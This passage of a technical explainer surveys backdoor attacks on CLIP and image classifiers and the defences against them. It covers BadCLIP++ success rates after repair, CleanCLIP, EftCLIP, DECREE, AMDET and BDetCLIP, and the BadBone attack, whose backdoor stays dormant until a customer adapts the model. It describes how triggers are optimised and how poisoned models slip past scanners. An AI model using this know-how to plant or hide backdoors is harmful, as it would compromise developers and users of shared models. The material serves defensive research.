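|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary patch | 97.0% | 64.5% | 17.1% | 38.8% |
| Warping | 98.4% | 32.5% | 14.2% | 2.1% |
| BadCLIP | 98.8% | 92.5% | 89.6% | 1.6% |
| BadCLIP++, poisoned data only | 98.9% | 93.4% | 81.1% | – |
| BadCLIP++, with control of training | 99.99% | 99.99% | 99.98% | 96.3% |

The most alarming figures are for an attacker who controls training. An attacker who can only supply data succeeds 81.1% of the time after CleanCLIP, less often than with the older BadCLIP, so hiding the caption still makes the backdoor somewhat less persistent. That attacker also tuned the trigger on the same public model the victim started from, so the result depends on knowing which model the victim will use. All the repairs lowered accuracy by about four to six points.

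The paper's abstract reports an attack success rate above 99.90% under nineteen defences, but its own results contradict this. The rate was 96.3% after CleanerCLIP and 0.37% after SafeCLIP. The attack failed against SafeCLIP, but that defence is hardly practical here because it also reduced the model's accuracy to 15.2%.

Liang and colleagues also offer a proof of why the backdoor persists. If the triggered pictures are close enough to the real banana photos, relative to the gap between banana photos and other photos, the clean and backdoor gradients don't point in opposite directions, so a small step of clean fine-tuning doesn't increase the backdoor's loss. The proof assumes small steps that stay near the poisoned weights, so it doesn't cover repairs that move the weights further and lose some accuracy.

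Attacks that place triggered pictures near real banana photos also threaten developers who use only the image encoder. In the same study, a linear classifier trained on the frozen encoder rarely inherited the ordinary patch backdoor, which succeeded 0.2% of the time on ImageNet, compared with 76.0% for BadCLIP and 87.4% for BadCLIP++. BadCLIP++'s trigger also worked 65.0% of the time after being printed and photographed, while BadCLIP's never did.

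### Repairs aimed at the trigger

CleanCLIP treats the whole model because the defender doesn't know where the problem is. *Robust Defense Strategies for Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (Hossain, Sajeeda and colleagues, 2025) introduces EftCLIP, which tries to locate the problem first. EftCLIP collects the poisoned model's top guesses about the objects in a picture, then uses a separate image-segmentation model to look for each object. If CLIP's first guess for a photo of a boat is "umbrella" and the segmentation model finds no umbrella, the mismatch suggests a trigger. The method repeats the comparison on cropped regions, lists the affected labels, and builds a clean fine-tuning set with more examples of those labels.

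EftCLIP's results are only slightly better than CleanCLIP's. On a model trained on 3 million pairs, it cut the patch's success rate from 99.9% to 9.7%, compared with 10.6% for CleanCLIP. On the 400-million-pair model, the rate fell to 13.9%, compared with 17.0%, and accuracy was about one point higher. The researchers used 100,000 and 250,000 pairs for fine-tuning, the same amounts as Bansal and colleagues, though they describe their set as compact. On the warping trigger, EftCLIP left a success rate of 12.3%, while Bansal and colleagues reported 0.1% for CleanCLIP in their own test.

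The search for the trigger was also easier than it would be in practice. Hossain and colleagues added the known patch to 500 or 1,000 pictures, then found 87% to 90% of those pictures. A real defender needs triggered pictures to search and may have none. Even a random sample of 10,000 pairs from the poisoned training set would contain only about five with the patch.

A defender with little data can leave the model's weights unchanged and train a small set of extra inputs, called visual prompts. *Defending Multimodal Backdoored Models by Repulsive Visual Prompt Tuning* (2024) attributes CLIP's vulnerability to how easily changes to an input alter its visual features. Its method trains the prompts with two losses. One reduces the cosine similarity between the features at each layer and those the model would normally produce. The other is the ordinary classification loss on a limited number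 of clean labelled images.

The prompts should leave only the features that help predict the labels. A trigger patch doesn't help predict them, so the model should stop responding to it. The paper reports that the method works against several attacks and on several benchmarks. Because the prompts are trained on one task's labels, a developer would probably have to repeat the repair for every new task.

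### Searching a model for a backdoor

Repairs reduce accuracy, so a developer would like to know whether a model needs one. DECREE, a 2023 method, examines an image encoder without a classifier or labels. It tries to reconstruct a trigger by searching for a small pattern that, when added to many unrelated pictures, gives them nearly the same embedding. A large enough pattern will do this to any encoder because it can cover the picture, but if a very small one is enough, the encoder probably has a backdoor. The defender needs the encoder's weights and a set of ordinary images.

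In Liang and colleagues' tests, DECREE raised no false alarms on clean models. It flagged 80% of models with an ordinary patch backdoor and 100% of those with a blended trigger, but only 30% of those with BadCLIP and 10% of those with BadCLIP++. Two other scanners flagged 30% and 20% of the BadCLIP++ models, but each also flagged 10% of the clean ones. All the reported rates are multiples of ten, so there were probably ten models per attack.

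DECREE can't search a text encoder the same way, because text consists of separate tokens and can't be changed gradually like pixels. CLIP's vocabulary has about 49,000 tokens, so more than 100 trillion three-token triggers are possible. *Assimilation Matters* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by searching for an embedding that need not correspond to any real word.

They rely on the same effect that T2IShield detects in image generators. When a prompt contains a trigger, the text encoder's attention concentrates on it, and the outputs for all the tokens become alike, with an average similarity of around 0.8. Their scanner, AMDET, inserts an adjustable embedding v at the start of thousands of ordinary prompts and minimises

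$$L(v)=-\sum_{m}\sum_{i,j}\cos(\hat x_i^m,\hat x_j^m)+\lambda\sum_m\cos(x^m,\hat x^m)+\gamma\sum_m\cos(\hat x^m,\hat x_{\text{anchor}}^m)$$

x^m is the encoder's output for prompt m, and x̂^m is its output after the insertion of v. The subscripts i and j refer to single tokens. The first term rewards a v that makes the tokens alike, and the second rewards one that changes the meaning of the prompt. The third compares the result with that of an "anchor" model, such as OpenAI's original CLIP, which the defender assumes to be clean. A backdoor should show up as an embedding that changes the suspect model's output but not the anchor's.

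The search also found such an embedding in OpenAI's CLIP text encoder. With it inserted, an image generator produced nearly the same picture from prompts about different things. Nobody had planted it, and Wang and colleagues regard it as a natural weakness, like the patterns that fool clean image classifiers. To avoid false alarms, AMDET checks how the loss changes around v, because the loss forms a smooth bowl in backdoored models and an irregular surface in clean ones.

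Wang and colleagues tested AMDET on 1,800 backdoored and 1,800 clean text encoders from CLIP and two related models. On average, it detected 88.9% of the backdoored encoders, and 91.9% of those it flagged were backdoored. A scan took under six minutes on one graphics card. It needed 4,000 prompts, which could come from a public collection or a language model, but no information about the training data.

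The second figure depends on half the tested models being backdoored. For CLIP encoders with triggers tied to a target text, the reported rates imply that AMDET wrongly flagged about 13% of the clean models. At those rates, if a developer scanned 1,000 shared encoders and ten were backdoored, AMDET would flag about nine of the ten and about 130 clean ones, so only about one in 15 flagged models would be backdoored.

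The researchers also tested an attacker who knows about the scanner and trains the backdoored encoder to keep its token outputs different from one another. AMDET still caught about 97% of these models, and the backdoor worked at least 97.5% of the time. This is a reasonable adaptive test, but it targets only one of AMDET's signals. The researchers considered only fixed triggers that always lead to the same target. AMDET also doesn't look for image triggers, so a developer would have to scan CLIP's image encoder separately. If the anchor had learned the backdoor from poisoned web data, comparing against it would be misleading.

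### Screening images at use

A developer who suspects a backdoor but can't remove it can try to catch triggered inputs. BDetCLIP, a 2024 method, uses the fact that a triggered image's embedding depends mostly on the trigger. A language model writes a proper description and a jumbled one for each class. An ordinary photo of a dog matches the proper description of a dog much better than the jumbled one. A triggered image matches both about equally well, so a small gap between the two similarities suggests a trigger.

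The defender doesn't need clean images or a copy of the weights, as long as the service returns embeddings. However, the check has to run on every image, and the developer needs a list of classes. It also assumes that the trigger has replaced the picture's meaning, but BadCLIP++ makes triggered images resemble real photos of the target. Liang and colleagues tested several such detectors, including BDetCLIP, and report that the detectors separated ordinary patch and warping triggers from clean images well but did little better than chance on BadCLIP++.

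| Method | What it does | What the defender needs |
|---|---|---|
| CleanCLIP | Repairs both encoders | Editable weights and about 100,000 clean pairs |
| EftCLIP | Repairs both encoders, concentrating on affected labels | The same, plus a segmentation model and some triggered images |
| Repulsive visual prompt tuning | Suppresses the trigger for one task | The model and a limited number of clean labelled images |
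| DECREE | Scans an image encoder | The encoder's weights and ordinary images |
| AMDET | Scans a text encoder | The encoder's weights, a clean related model and 4,000 prompts |
| BDetCLIP | Screens images one at a time | The model's embeddings, a list of classes and a language model |

### A backdoor that waits for the customer

A model can also pass a scan because its backdoor isn't active yet. *BadBone* (Yang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with image classifiers that developers adapt by visual prompt learning. The developer keeps the downloaded model, the backbone, unchanged and trains a frame of pixels to put around every input picture. A fixed table maps the model's original labels to the new ones. This way, a model trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes can sort small pictures into ten new categories.

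In *BadBone*, the backdoor works only when both the frame and the trigger are present. The attacker supplies the model but never sees the customer's frame, so they have to guess what it will be like. They collect a "shadow" dataset similar to the customer's and alternate between two steps. They first train a frame for the current model, as the customer would. They then hold that frame fixed and change the model to reduce

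$$L=\gamma L_{\text{trigger}}+\beta L_{\text{clean}}+\alpha L_{\text{original}}$$

The first term is low when framed pictures with the trigger get the attacker's label, the second when framed pictures without the trigger get the right label, and the third when the model still does its original ImageNet task well. The attacker repeats the two steps to prepare the model for whatever frame a customer is likely to train.

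On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, the attack succeeded 98.66% of the time with a ResNet-50. According to Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model*, the trigger without a frame succeeded 0.10% of the time in one test, the same as on a clean model. Random guessing among 1,000 classes would give the same rate.

The researchers ran six published defences against the poisoned models. Neural Cleanse and ABS, two scanners that try to reconstruct triggers or probe for them, rated all six poisoned models as clean. A third scanner, MNTD, detected most of the larger models but missed most of the ResNets. One repair method suppressed the backdoor but damaged the model too badly for it to be usable, and another left the backdoor in place.

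Help Net Security also describes the attack's limits. The attack works only if the customer uses prompt learning and follows the provider's recommended table of labels. If the shadow dataset is too unlike the customer's data, the adapted model can be nearly useless at its intended task, which the customer would notice. There is no record of anyone using the attack on a deployed system. The tests used image classifiers, so they don't show that the attack works on CLIP or an assistant.

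Even so, the attack shows the limits of scanning a model only when it arrives. A developer should repeat the scan after adapting the model, with the prompts or new layers in place. The same applies to prompt tuning used as a repair, because a prompt trained to suppress one backdoor also changes the model's input, and a provider could have anticipated that change. Yang and colleagues suggest, according to Help Net Security, checking separately how the model responds to the prompt alone and to the trigger alone. The second check is difficult for a defender who doesn't know the trigger.
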